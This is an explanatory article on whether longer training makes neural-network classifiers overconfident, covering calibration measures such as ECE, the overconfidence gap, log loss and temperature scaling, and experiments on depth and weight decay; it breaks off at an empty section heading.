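# Does longer training make neural networks overconfident?

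## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

A neural-network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes and reports a probability with each answer, such as a 90% probability that a photograph shows a cat. The classifier is overconfident when these probabilities are, on average, higher than the share of its answers that are right. The hypothesis is that as training continues, the reported probabilities rise faster than accuracy on new data, so the network ends up overconfident even if it was not earlier.

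People who use these probabilities often act on them as well as on the network's answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical system that passes low-confidence images to a physician. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when the confidence of its obstacle-detection network is low. Overconfidence undermines both safeguards because mistakes come with high probabilities, so they seldom trigger a physician's review or a check against other sensors.

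### From raw scores to confidence

Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and fox. For each photograph the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits; say they are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. The example gives 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for fox. The network's answer is the most probable class, cat, and its confidence is the probability of that class, 67%. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct across a set of photographs. Each photograph has its own confidence, so comparing the two means averaging confidence over the same set. Calibration is the agreement between accuracy and confidence at every level of confidence. In an example from Guo and colleagues,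 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

Softmax confidence depends on the size of the logits as well as their order. Doubling all three logits, to 4, 2 and 0, leaves the answer as cat but raises the confidence to 87%. A network can therefore become more confident without changing any of its answers, which is why its confidence can differ from its accuracy.

### What training does to confidence

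Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the logits. The usual measure of how well the network predicts the labels is log loss, also known as cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the photograph shows a cat, a probability of 67% for "cat" gives a loss of 0.41, and a probability of 87% gives a loss of 0.14. Training takes the labelled examples in small batches, and after each batch it shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

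Researchers keep some of their labelled data out of training. They use validation data to compare settings and decide when to stop, and test data only for the final measurement. "Held-out data" covers both. For example, the image collection CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, train on 45,000 of them, validate on 5,000 and test on 10,000. They train most of their image networks for 200 epochs in batches of 128, so training uses each picture 200 times and updates the weights about 70,000 times.

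Regularisation is anything in training that limits how closely a network fits its training examples. Weight decay, which according to Guo and colleagues used to be the main form, pulls the weights towards zero at each step. A simple version might multiply every weight by 0.9999 before applying the correction from the loss. By shrinking the weights, weight decay tends to shrink the logits too, which lowers the network's confidence.

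Averaged over the whole population of possible examples, log loss is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities are the true ones. But a training set is finite, and it usually carries one label per picture with no indication of doubt, so the loss on any single training picture is lowest when the labelled class has a probability of 100%. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its accuracy on those examples cannot improve, but the loss can still fall if the logits grow, as it fell from 0.41 to 0.14 in the cat example. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, describes late training as a push towards putting all of the probability on the label.

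The network also produces larger logits on new pictures, including those it gets wrong. Suppose the photograph above shows a dog. Doubling the logits then raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14, because the network puts more probability on the wrong class. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) points out that, on test data in general, if one logit exceeds the others, scaling them all up drives confidence towards 100%, whether or not the answer is correct.

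This is only an intuition. It leaves open how fast the growth is, whether ordinary weight decay is enough to stop it, and what happens to a network that never classifies all its training data correctly.

### Two curves on held-out data

More exactly, the hypothesis is that, from some point in training, a network's mean confidence rises faster than its accuracy. Both are measured on the same held-out data at every checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at intervals during training. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy.

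Suppose that accuracy rises from 75% at epoch 60 to 77% at epoch 200, while mean confidence rises from 76% to 88%. The gap between them grows from 1 percentage point to 11, even though the network has become a slightly better classifier. The hypothesis doesn't require accuracy to fall or stay the same.

The hypothesis has a part about slope (confidence rises faster than accuracy) and a part about level (confidence ends up above accuracy). An experiment can confirm the first without the second. For example, a network with 65% confidence and 75% accuracy is underconfident, and if its confidence then rose ten points more than its accuracy, the two would match on average.

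The data must also be held out, because a network that classifies every training picture correctly at 99% confidence has almost no gap on those pictures, however overconfident it is on new ones. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. It compares several optimisers, which are the rules that convert the loss into changes to the weights. With one of them, Muon, calibration error fell to nearly zero on the training images, but the network was severely overconfident on the test images.

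### From 2005 to 2017

Twenty years ago, neural networks had a reputation for being well calibrated. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods and found that neural networks were among those that predict well-calibrated probabilities. They trained networks of many sizes on eight two-class tasks, including letter recognition, medical data and a problem from a particle accelerator, with 4,000 training cases per task. Correcting the networks' probabilities after training appeared to help on only one task, and only slightly. The plots supporting this finding show the best-calibrated model for each task, so they are a poor guide to how well calibrated a typical network was. But in a separate comparison, they chose models by performance and averaged the results over all eight tasks. The correction made the networks'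 probabilities worse there, which is consistent with the networks already being well calibrated.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported, "with great surprise", that newer networks had lost this property. Their opening example compares a 110-layer image classifier, whose average confidence was well above its accuracy, with a 5-layer network of an older design, whose confidence and accuracy roughly matched. Between the two papers, the number of classes rose from two to a hundred, networks grew much deeper, and weight decay became less common, so the contrast in their results does not show which of these changes mattered. Neither paper's main comparison varies the number of epochs.

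### Three claims under one name

"Longer training makes networks overconfident" can mean that some networks become overconfident when trained longer, that networks generally do, or that the length of training itself causes the overconfidence. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The existence claim is the easiest to establish, since one careful training run is enough. Xie and colleagues continued training Llama3-8B, a language model, on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, while calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. Later work would count against the existence claim only if it showed that the reported cases are not real, for example because they disappear when someone repeats the runs from other random starting points or because the measurement method produced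 them.

The general claim is much stronger. Xie and colleagues make it, calling the better calibration of early checkpoints "a general phenomenon" based on results from image classifiers and language models. An ordinary training run whose gap stays flat or narrows to the end would count against the claim, and a whole class of such runs would refute it. The claim must also be limited to training with log loss, or something close to it, because Morosini and colleagues found systematic underconfidence when they trained with squared error instead.

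The strongest counter-evidence seems to come from Minderer and colleagues, who measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the most recent families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. This is strong evidence against the idea that modern, accurate networks are generally overconfident, but weaker evidence against the two-curve hypothesis, because they compared the families using finished models. A finished model with a small gap may have had an even smaller one halfway through training, and the only way to find out is to measure its checkpoints.

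The causal claim is the hardest to define. An untrained network typically gives every class about the same probability and is right about as often as chance, so overconfidence must arise during training, and training length is always involved in that weak sense. A stronger claim is worth testing. If two runs differ only in the number of epochs, the longer one should end with the larger gap between confidence and accuracy, across different network sizes, datasets and strengths of regularisation.

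Guo and colleagues linked poor calibration to greater model capacity and a lack of regularisation, but wrote that they "cannot claim causality". Wang adds scarce training data to these factors. *h-calibration* (2025) still described the cause of overconfidence as "hypothesised or empirically observed" to be associated with overfitting, which means fitting peculiarities of the training set that do not carry over to new data.

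These rival explanations make different predictions. If the cause is repetition of the same examples, a network trained for just as many steps on fresh examples should show no growing gap. If the cause is weak regularisation, enough weight decay should hold the gap steady however many epochs follow. If the cause is network size, a small network should stay calibrated however long it trains. Any of these results would be evidence against training length as a cause by itself, though length could still be one of several contributing factors.

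The amount of training data may also affect the accuracy curve. The 2020 paper on dataset quality includes a theorem about a simplified setting in which a large and a small training set both lead to classifiers with arbitrarily high confidence, but the classifier from the small set is less accurate. In that setting, long training raises confidence, while the amount of data determines accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy then depends on both training length and the amount of data, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one of them.

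Minderer and colleagues separated some of these factors in an experiment on BiT, a family of image networks that are first trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then on the task at hand. They varied the number of pretraining examples while holding the number of steps constant, then varied the number of steps while holding the examples constant. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, while the number of examples had no significant effect on calibration. With the steps fixed, using fewer examples means repeating each one more often, so the result suggests that longer training, rather than repetition, worsens calibration, at least in the pretraining of this family.

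## How overconfidence is measured at a checkpoint

The finding that BiT is worse calibrated can mean that its probabilities are too high or too low. The hypothesis concerns only probabilities that are too high, so testing it requires measures that distinguish the two and still work while accuracy is changing.

### Perfect calibration and the reliability diagram

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

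$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

$\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ is the correct label, and $\hat{P}$ is the network's confidence in its answer. For the network to be calibrated, a share $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ must be correct.

Researchers cannot check calibration at each exact confidence value with a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously and two answers seldom have exactly the same value. They therefore sort the answers into bins, which are ranges of confidence such as 0.8 to 0.9. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the share of right answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. A reliability diagram plots $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ against $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. A perfectly calibrated network has all its points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one has points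 below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a bin of five answers can look as important as a bin of five thousand.

### Gap, calibration error and scoring rules

With $n$ answers, the overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is also the weighted sum of the differences in the bins:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)$$

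The choice of bins makes no difference here, because the sum always gives back the two overall averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) differs only in taking the absolute value in each bin before adding up:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The maximum calibration error is the largest absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in any bin. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most. It depends on a single bin, often a small one, so it varies a lot by chance.

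Log loss and the Brier score need no bins. If $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ on example $i$, $c_i$ is the correct class, and $y_{i,k}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_{i,c_i} \qquad \text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k (p_{i,k}-y_{i,k})^2$$

Log loss and the Brier score also have simpler versions that use only the confidence in the first-ranked answer and whether that answer is right. An answer with confidence $p$ has a log loss of $-\ln p$ if it is right and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is wrong. Its Brier score is $(1-p)^2$ if it is right and $p^2$ if it is wrong.

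Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that no other probabilities have a lower expected score than the true ones. For the simpler Brier score this takes one line. Suppose that answers of a certain kind are right with probability $q$ and the network gives them confidence $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first term is the squared calibration error. It is the only term that depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p=q$. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the confidence is exactly right, and it shrinks if the network gets better at separating the cases it can answer from those it can't.

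ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who always predicts 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while one who states the true probabilities has an ECE of at least 1/3. The truthful forecaster's ECE can be this high when the true probabilities all differ and each prediction is in its own group, because a group of one is either 0% or 100% right.

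### Two checkpoints compared

In this invented example, a network answers the same 1,000 test questions at checkpoint A and again later in training, at checkpoint B. At each checkpoint, its answers fall into two groups by confidence.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| More confident group | 500 answers at 0.90, 440 right | 800 answers at 0.98, 664 right |
| Less confident group | 500 answers at 0.50, 260 right | 200 answers at 0.60, 76 right |
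| Accuracy | 70% | 74% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 90.4% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | 0.164 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.164 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Log loss on the first answer | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Brier score on the first answer | 0.178 | 0.188 |

The network has become more accurate, but its probabilities have become worse by every other measure in the table. Each of the 136 wrong answers to which the network gave a probability of 0.98 has a log loss of 3.91, and together they account for 0.53 of the 0.70 log loss at B.

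ECE alone does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. If 1,000 answers at 60% confidence were 76.4% right, the ECE would also be 0.164, but the network would be underconfident. A rising ECE during training is therefore not enough to show that overconfidence is growing.

The gap's sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel. At checkpoint A, the confident group is 2 points overconfident and the other group is 2 points underconfident, so the gap is zero although neither group is exactly calibrated. The gap would still be zero if half the answers were 30 points overconfident and half were 30 points underconfident.

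ECE is the overconfident part of the error plus the underconfident part, and the gap is the overconfident part minus the underconfident part. The overconfident part is therefore half the sum of ECE and the gap, which is 0.01 at A and 0.164 at B. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove a similar split for the true calibration error in *V-ECE* and show how to estimate each part.

Log loss has a different weakness. It mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the confidence at B had matched the accuracy of each group, 0.83 and 0.38, the log loss would have been 0.50, lower than the 0.53 at A. In this example, the network got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration got worse, and the worse calibration had the larger effect on log loss. At another checkpoint, the improvement could have the larger effect, and log loss would fall while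 overconfidence grew.

If training continued until every confidence reached 1, all answers would land in the top bin, where mean confidence is 1. ECE would then be

$$|\mathrm{acc}-1|=1-\mathrm{acc}$$

which is the error rate. With the accuracy of checkpoint B that would be 0.26. The gap would have the same value, and it can never exceed the error rate, because mean confidence cannot go above 1. Log loss has no such ceiling and becomes infinite as soon as one answer with a confidence of exactly 1 is wrong.

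A network that is right 98% of the time can be at most 2 points overconfident on average, however long it trains, so a small gap between confidence and accuracy may only reflect high accuracy. Guo and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) below 1% on only two of their datasets, one of house numbers and one of news articles. The networks there had error rates of about 2% and 3%, and the ratio of ECE to error was similar to that on the other datasets. ECE can also fall late in training simply because accuracy is still improving while confidence is already at its maximum.

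### Temperature as a measure of overconfidence

Temperature scaling is a correction applied after training. It divides all logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$\hat{q}=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart, without changing the network's answers. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on validation data while keeping the network's weights fixed.

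The fitted temperature also works as a diagnosis. Write $\beta=1/T$, and let $z_c$ be the logit of the correct class. The slope of the log loss with respect to $\beta$ is the average over the validation examples of

$$\sum_k p_k z_k - z_c$$

The sum is the logit the correct class would have on average if the network's probabilities were true, and $z_c$ is its actual logit. If the sum exceeds $z_c$ on average at $T=1$, the probabilities put too much weight on the classes with high logits. Lowering $\beta$ then reduces the loss, so the best temperature is above 1. Log loss is convex in $\beta$, so there is no second minimum below $T=1$.

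In the earlier example, the logits were 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and an expected logit of about 1.58. If the network gives these logits for each of 100 photographs, of which 50 show cats, 30 dogs and 20 foxes, the mean logit of the correct classes is only 1.3. This is below the expected logit, so the network is overconfident. The best temperature is about 2.1, which lowers the confidence in "cat" to about 50%, the share of cats.

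Correcting with this single number removes most of the measured error on real networks. Guo and colleagues report that it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. A correction with a separate factor for each class did no better, and its factors were nearly equal. The main problem was therefore the overall size of the logits, as one would expect if late training mostly enlarges them. But these networks had already finished training, so the result doesn't show when their logits became too large.

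A fitted temperature only slightly above 1 is weak evidence of overconfidence. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) found that the temperature with the lowest calibration error differs from the one with the lowest log loss. This may be partly because log loss covers the probabilities of all classes, while ECE covers only the highest. Like the gap, the temperature is an overall figure, so some groups of answers can be underconfident even when it is above 1.

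### Bins and the errors they cause

Binned ECE has two sources of error, one that makes it too low and one that makes it too high. Wide bins make it too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned error is never higher than the true error but can be far lower. For any set of bins, they can construct data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In a test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they recalibrated a network and then measured its error with different numbers of bins. The error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. They used a root-mean-square version of the measure but report similar findings for ECE.

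Narrow bins instead make ECE too high. With few answers in a bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and the absolute value turns every chance difference into a positive error. If checkpoint A were perfectly calibrated, with 90% and 50% of its answers right in the long run, chance alone would still give an average ECE of about 0.014 with 500 answers per group, so the measured 0.02 is hardly evidence of miscalibration. If the confidences were slightly more spread out and split into 20 bins of 50 answers, chance alone would give about 0.045. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026), once the bins are fine enough to reveal miscalibration, using four times as many halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

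In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulating answers from a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidences, so any ECE above zero had to come from the estimator. With 15 equal-width bins and samples of 200 answers, the estimates were systematically and substantially too high. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

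If an early checkpoint is nearly calibrated and a later one is clearly overconfident, chance inflates the first ECE more than the second, so the measured rise is too small. The choice of bins also matters less as overconfidence spreads across them. Once confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, regardless of how the bins are drawn. Nixon and colleagues observe that one or two bins typically contribute most of ECE, because networks give most of their answers at high confidence. With 15 equal-width bins, every answer above 93.3% confidence falls into the last one.

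An experiment in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows how the choice of measure matters more as the error shrinks. It tested a widely used image network on 40,000 ImageNet pictures with three measures: ordinary ECE, a version that adapts its bins to the data, and a version without bins. These gave 9.42%, 9.44% and 9.44% before temperature scaling, and 2.59%, 5.46% and 2.60% after it. So a large rise in ECE during training probably doesn't come from the binning, but a rise from 1% to 2% could.

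### Better estimators

The simplest remedy is to use bins that each hold the same number of answers. Roelofs and colleagues found that such bins have less bias than bins of equal width. Another remedy, the debiased estimator from weather forecasting, estimates how much of each bin's error is due to chance and subtracts it. Roelofs and colleagues added a third, ECE-sweep, which uses as many equal-sized bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. In their simulations, the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models and ECE-sweep did better for miscalibrated ones. They also used each measure to choose among three correction methods for ten image networks. Ordinary ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three networks, and ECE-sweep did for seven.

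*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) measures calibration error without bins. At each confidence level, it averages the difference between outcome and prediction over all answers, giving the most weight to answers with similar confidence. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages. The width of the weighting replaces the bin width, and the method sets it from the data, in proportion to the calibration error it finds. On one example, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smooth ECE was 0.138 ± 0.016.

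Smoothing also fixes a problem with exact, unbinned ECE, which can jump when the predictions hardly change. For example, if half of a set of pictures show cats and half show dogs, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 every time has an ECE of zero. If it instead gave "cat" 0.51 for every cat and 0.49 for every dog, it would be right every time with a confidence of 0.51, so its ECE would be 0.49. The smooth version changes only slightly. A small smooth ECE also guarantees that a small average change to the probabilities would make them perfectly calibrated. Like ECE, it has no sign, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is still needed to tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

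Calibration error is how much the best possible correction to a model's probabilities would reduce its loss. Berta and colleagues estimate it by fitting a correction on one part of the test data and measuring the reduction in loss on another part. An imperfect correction reduces the loss by less than the best one would, so on average the estimate is never too high. To check the method, they took the predictions of 344 real classifiers and drew new labels from known probabilities, so that they also knew the true error. On two-class problems, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of cases, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. This comparison is limited because many of the two-class models were well calibrated to begin with.

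In that study, 15 equal-sized bins estimated the two-class version of ECE about as accurately as the standard version of the new method. When the task was to rank models by calibration error, the estimators that fit and measure on the same data did better. A test of the hypothesis can reasonably use equal-sized bins, because whether the first answer is right is a two-class question and comparing checkpoints is a kind of ranking.

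*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, for the squared form of the error, no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true value as data accumulate without an assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. Recent studies of language models also use different estimators. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 11 equal-sized bins for 1,000 questions, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses the smooth version with a fixed width of 0.05.

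The number of bins can change ECE even for one model on one test. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 while answering a large multiple-choice exam. Switching between 10 and 20 bins changed ECE by up to about 13% of its value, because the stated confidences clustered at a few round numbers. Small differences between ECE values from different papers therefore mean little. A change between checkpoints is more trustworthy if all the values come from the same estimator with the same settings.

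### Calibrated but uninformative

A network can be well calibrated even when its confidences are useless, and a better estimate of calibration error would not reveal the problem. Chidambaram and Ge kept the answers of their ImageNet network, which were 85.14% right, but replaced every confidence with the same number, the network's accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 pictures. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, compared with 2.59% for temperature scaling, and accuracy did not change. Judged by ECE and accuracy, the two numbers that many papers report, this was the best of the methods compared, even though its confidence no longer distinguished clear pictures from doubtful ones.

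The trick was visible in the proper scoring rules, where the Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275 and log loss rose from 0.65 to 1.45. The rise in log loss somewhat overstates the harm, because Chidambaram and Ge also had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. By simple arithmetic, that step accounts for about 1.03 of the 1.45. The Brier score also rose, and it is much less sensitive to that step.

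The uninformative network matters for a study of training length because every run starts near one, with confidence and accuracy both at about chance level and ECE close to zero. Almost any training then raises ECE at some point. If a comparison starts from the first checkpoints, training would therefore appear to harm calibration, even though log loss would show that the probabilities were becoming far more useful.

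### What a test over training should report

A sound test plots accuracy and mean confidence as separate curves, because the gap between them can also grow when confidence stays level and accuracy falls, which is a different failure from the one in the hypothesis. The test should also track expected calibration error (ECE), using the same estimator and bins for the whole run. If ECE rises while the gap stays flat, the network is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, and a few reliability diagrams from different stages of training would show which.

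Confidence can be well calibrated but uninformative, so the test should include log loss and the Brier score on the same examples. It should also report a temperature fitted to validation data at each checkpoint. If the overconfidence comes from logits that have grown too large, the temperature should rise above 1 and keep rising as training continues, and dividing the logits by it should remove most of the gap between confidence and accuracy on the test data.

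All of these numbers need a margin of error. The gap is an average over answers, so its margin is easy to compute. It is about 2.5 percentage points either way for the 1,000 answers at checkpoint B, and would be about 0.8 points for 10,000 answers of the same kind. For the difference between two checkpoints, the margin comes from repeatedly resampling the test examples with replacement and recomputing both gaps each time. This accounts for the same pictures being hard at both checkpoints, but not for random variation between training runs. The test should therefore also repeat the training from several random starting points and show how much the curves differ.

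## A ResNet on CIFAR-100 in 2017 and the same test in 2026

Much of the case for the hypothesis goes back to a single training run that Guo and colleagues plotted in 2017. The network was a 110-layer ResNet, an image classifier in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. They trained it on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen blocks during training. They divided the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, by ten at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375.

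### The run from 2017

Test error and test log loss both dropped at epoch 250. Over the rest of training, error fell from 29% to 27%, but log loss rose. The extra epochs made the network more accurate but made its predicted probabilities worse, at least as measured by log loss.

Guo and colleagues' explanation is that training keeps pushing the network towards full confidence even after it has fitted nearly all the training pictures, and a network with more capacity can get closer to it. The network then overfits in its probabilities, while its answers on new pictures keep improving. They call this a concrete explanation of miscalibration, but they do not claim that capacity or weak regularisation causes it.

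The explanation also requires confidence gained on training pictures to carry over to new ones. Joo and Chung (2020) checked this in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* while training a ResNet on CIFAR-100. The average logarithm of the confidence stayed very close between training pictures and unseen ones, while the log loss differed far more. So the network was about as confident on new pictures as on training pictures, even though its probabilities fitted the new labels much less well.

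Underconfidence or a poorer separation of right and wrong answers could also have raised the log loss in the 2017 test, so the rise alone does not prove that the network became overconfident. The paper's supplement provides most of the missing evidence, because it also reports entropy and the fitted temperature during training on CIFAR-100.

The entropy of a prediction is the log loss the network would have on average if its own probabilities were true:

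$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Since $\ln p_k=z_k-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, subtracting the entropy from the log loss leaves

$$-\ln p_c-H=\sum_k p_k z_k-z_c$$

The average of the right-hand side is a slope, and its sign determines whether the best temperature is above or below 1. If log loss is higher than entropy on average, the network does worse than its own probabilities imply, and the best temperature is above 1. In the earlier example with 50 cats, 30 dogs and 20 foxes, the log loss is 1.11 and the entropy is 0.83, so the best temperature is above 1.

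In the supplement's plot, entropy falls steadily while log loss turns upwards, so the difference between them grows from that point on. The fitted temperature rises throughout training, as one would expect if the logits were growing too large. This rise is much better evidence of growing overconfidence than log loss alone. But the plot has no curve of mean confidence, so it doesn't show when confidence first exceeded accuracy, or by how many percentage points.

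After training, a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth had an ECE of 12.7% and an error of 24.9% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 1.0% and the log loss from 1.12 to 0.86. The plotted run had an error of 27%, so these figures probably come from a different run.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time and measured the ECE of the trained networks. On CIFAR-100, they made a ResNet deeper while keeping 64 filters in each layer, and then made a 14-layer ResNet wider. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated, and ECE grew substantially with both depth and width. Lower error can't explain the increase, because the more accurate a network is, the less its confidence can exceed its accuracy.

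Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network so that they have a similar mean and spread in every batch. Adding it to a 6-layer network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, whether the learning rate was low or high.

To test weight decay, they again used a 110-layer ResNet, with batch normalisation and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures) as its only other regularisation. Accuracy peaked at a middle setting, but calibration kept improving well beyond it as they added more weight decay. ECE rose slightly at the strongest settings, perhaps because so much weight decay hampered training.

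None of these sweeps varies the length of training. Their results fit the explanation based on training loss, but there are two possible reasons. A large network may fit the training set sooner, leaving more epochs for its confidence to rise. Its confidence may also rise faster in each epoch. Final ECE values combine these effects, but measuring ECE at several checkpoints for each network size could separate them.

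The effect of depth is also less general than the 2017 sweep suggests. Xie and colleagues trained ResNets of 50 and 101 layers with the same settings, three times each. The deeper network was more accurate on all three datasets, but its ECE was almost the same. It was 3.3% against the shallower network's 3.4% on CIFAR-10, 9.0% against 9.2% on CIFAR-100, and 6.0% against 5.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. Both networks may already have been large enough to fit the training set easily, in which case extra layers would add little.

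### Later experiments with weight decay

The weight-decay result has held up better. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) trained networks on images, news articles, tables of forest data and chemical compounds represented as graphs. They mainly studied averaging several networks, but they also report the single networks' average test results. The table gives these results without weight decay and at the settings they selected. Each network trained for 100 epochs, or 200 for the compounds.

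| Data | Weight decay | Error | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures (CIFAR-10) | 0 | 8.08% | 5.8% | 0.447 |
| | 0.00056 | 4.88% | 1.3% | 0.157 |
| | 0.00075 | 4.91% | 1.2% | 0.160 |
| Compounds (NCI1) | 0 | 19.02% | 14.3% | 1.072 |
| | 0.0027 | 19.28% | 5.1% | 0.485 |
| | 0.0032 | 20.10% | 4.2% | 0.480 |
| Forest data (Covertype) | 0 | 3.25% | 0.7% | 0.092 |
| | 0.000018 | 3.27% | 0.6% | 0.088 |
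| | 0.000056 | 3.39% | 0.3% | 0.088 |
| News articles (AG News) | 0 | 12.09% | 10.3% | 1.085 |
| | 0.000056 | 9.96% | 4.5% | 0.341 |

For the compounds and the forest data, the strongest weight decay in the table gave the lowest ECE and the highest error, much as in 2017. For the pictures and the news articles, weight decay lowered both. Without any weight decay, the network for compounds was right about 81% of the time on a task with two classes, but its probabilities were so bad that its log loss was 1.07, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving both classes 50% every time.

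For each dataset, every row used the same number of epochs, but ECE was two to five times as high without weight decay as at the strongest setting. So training length alone doesn't determine calibration error. However, Fredsgaard and Schmidt selected the non-zero settings for low validation log loss, which rewards good calibration, so the table doesn't show what even stronger weight decay would do.

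Joo and Chung also tried stronger weight decay. In their ResNet, ECE improved up to a rate of 0.001, ten times the usual value for this type of network. Beyond that, accuracy and calibration no longer improved together, and from 0.003 upwards all the weights collapsed to zero. At 0.003, the decay shrank the weights faster than the loss gradients could increase them, and the collapse came at about epoch 50.

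They also compared the size of the logits with the size temperature scaling would give them. The logits were still much too large at every rate up to 0.001, and no setting in the sweep brought them down to the right size without destroying the network. Weight decay therefore reduced the overconfidence but could not remove it. The limit of 0.003 does not apply to every network, since the network for compounds trained successfully at 0.0032.

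Other experiments also count against the simple rule that more weight decay improves calibration. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) compared weight-decay rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001 and found the best calibration at 0.0005. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found no clear trend in ECE across weight-decay rates. However, it tested pretrained networks on images of a different kind from their training images, and such a shift can harm calibration for reasons unrelated to weight decay.

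The clearest exception involves underconfident networks. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) studies graph networks, which classify linked items such as documents and whose confidence is often too low. Reducing weight decay in the last layer improved their calibration. The paper attributes weight decay's effect on calibration mainly to that layer, and found that changing it throughout the network was far less effective. Weight decay therefore seems to improve calibration by lowering confidence, which helps only when confidence is too high.

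### Calibration error during training, 2026

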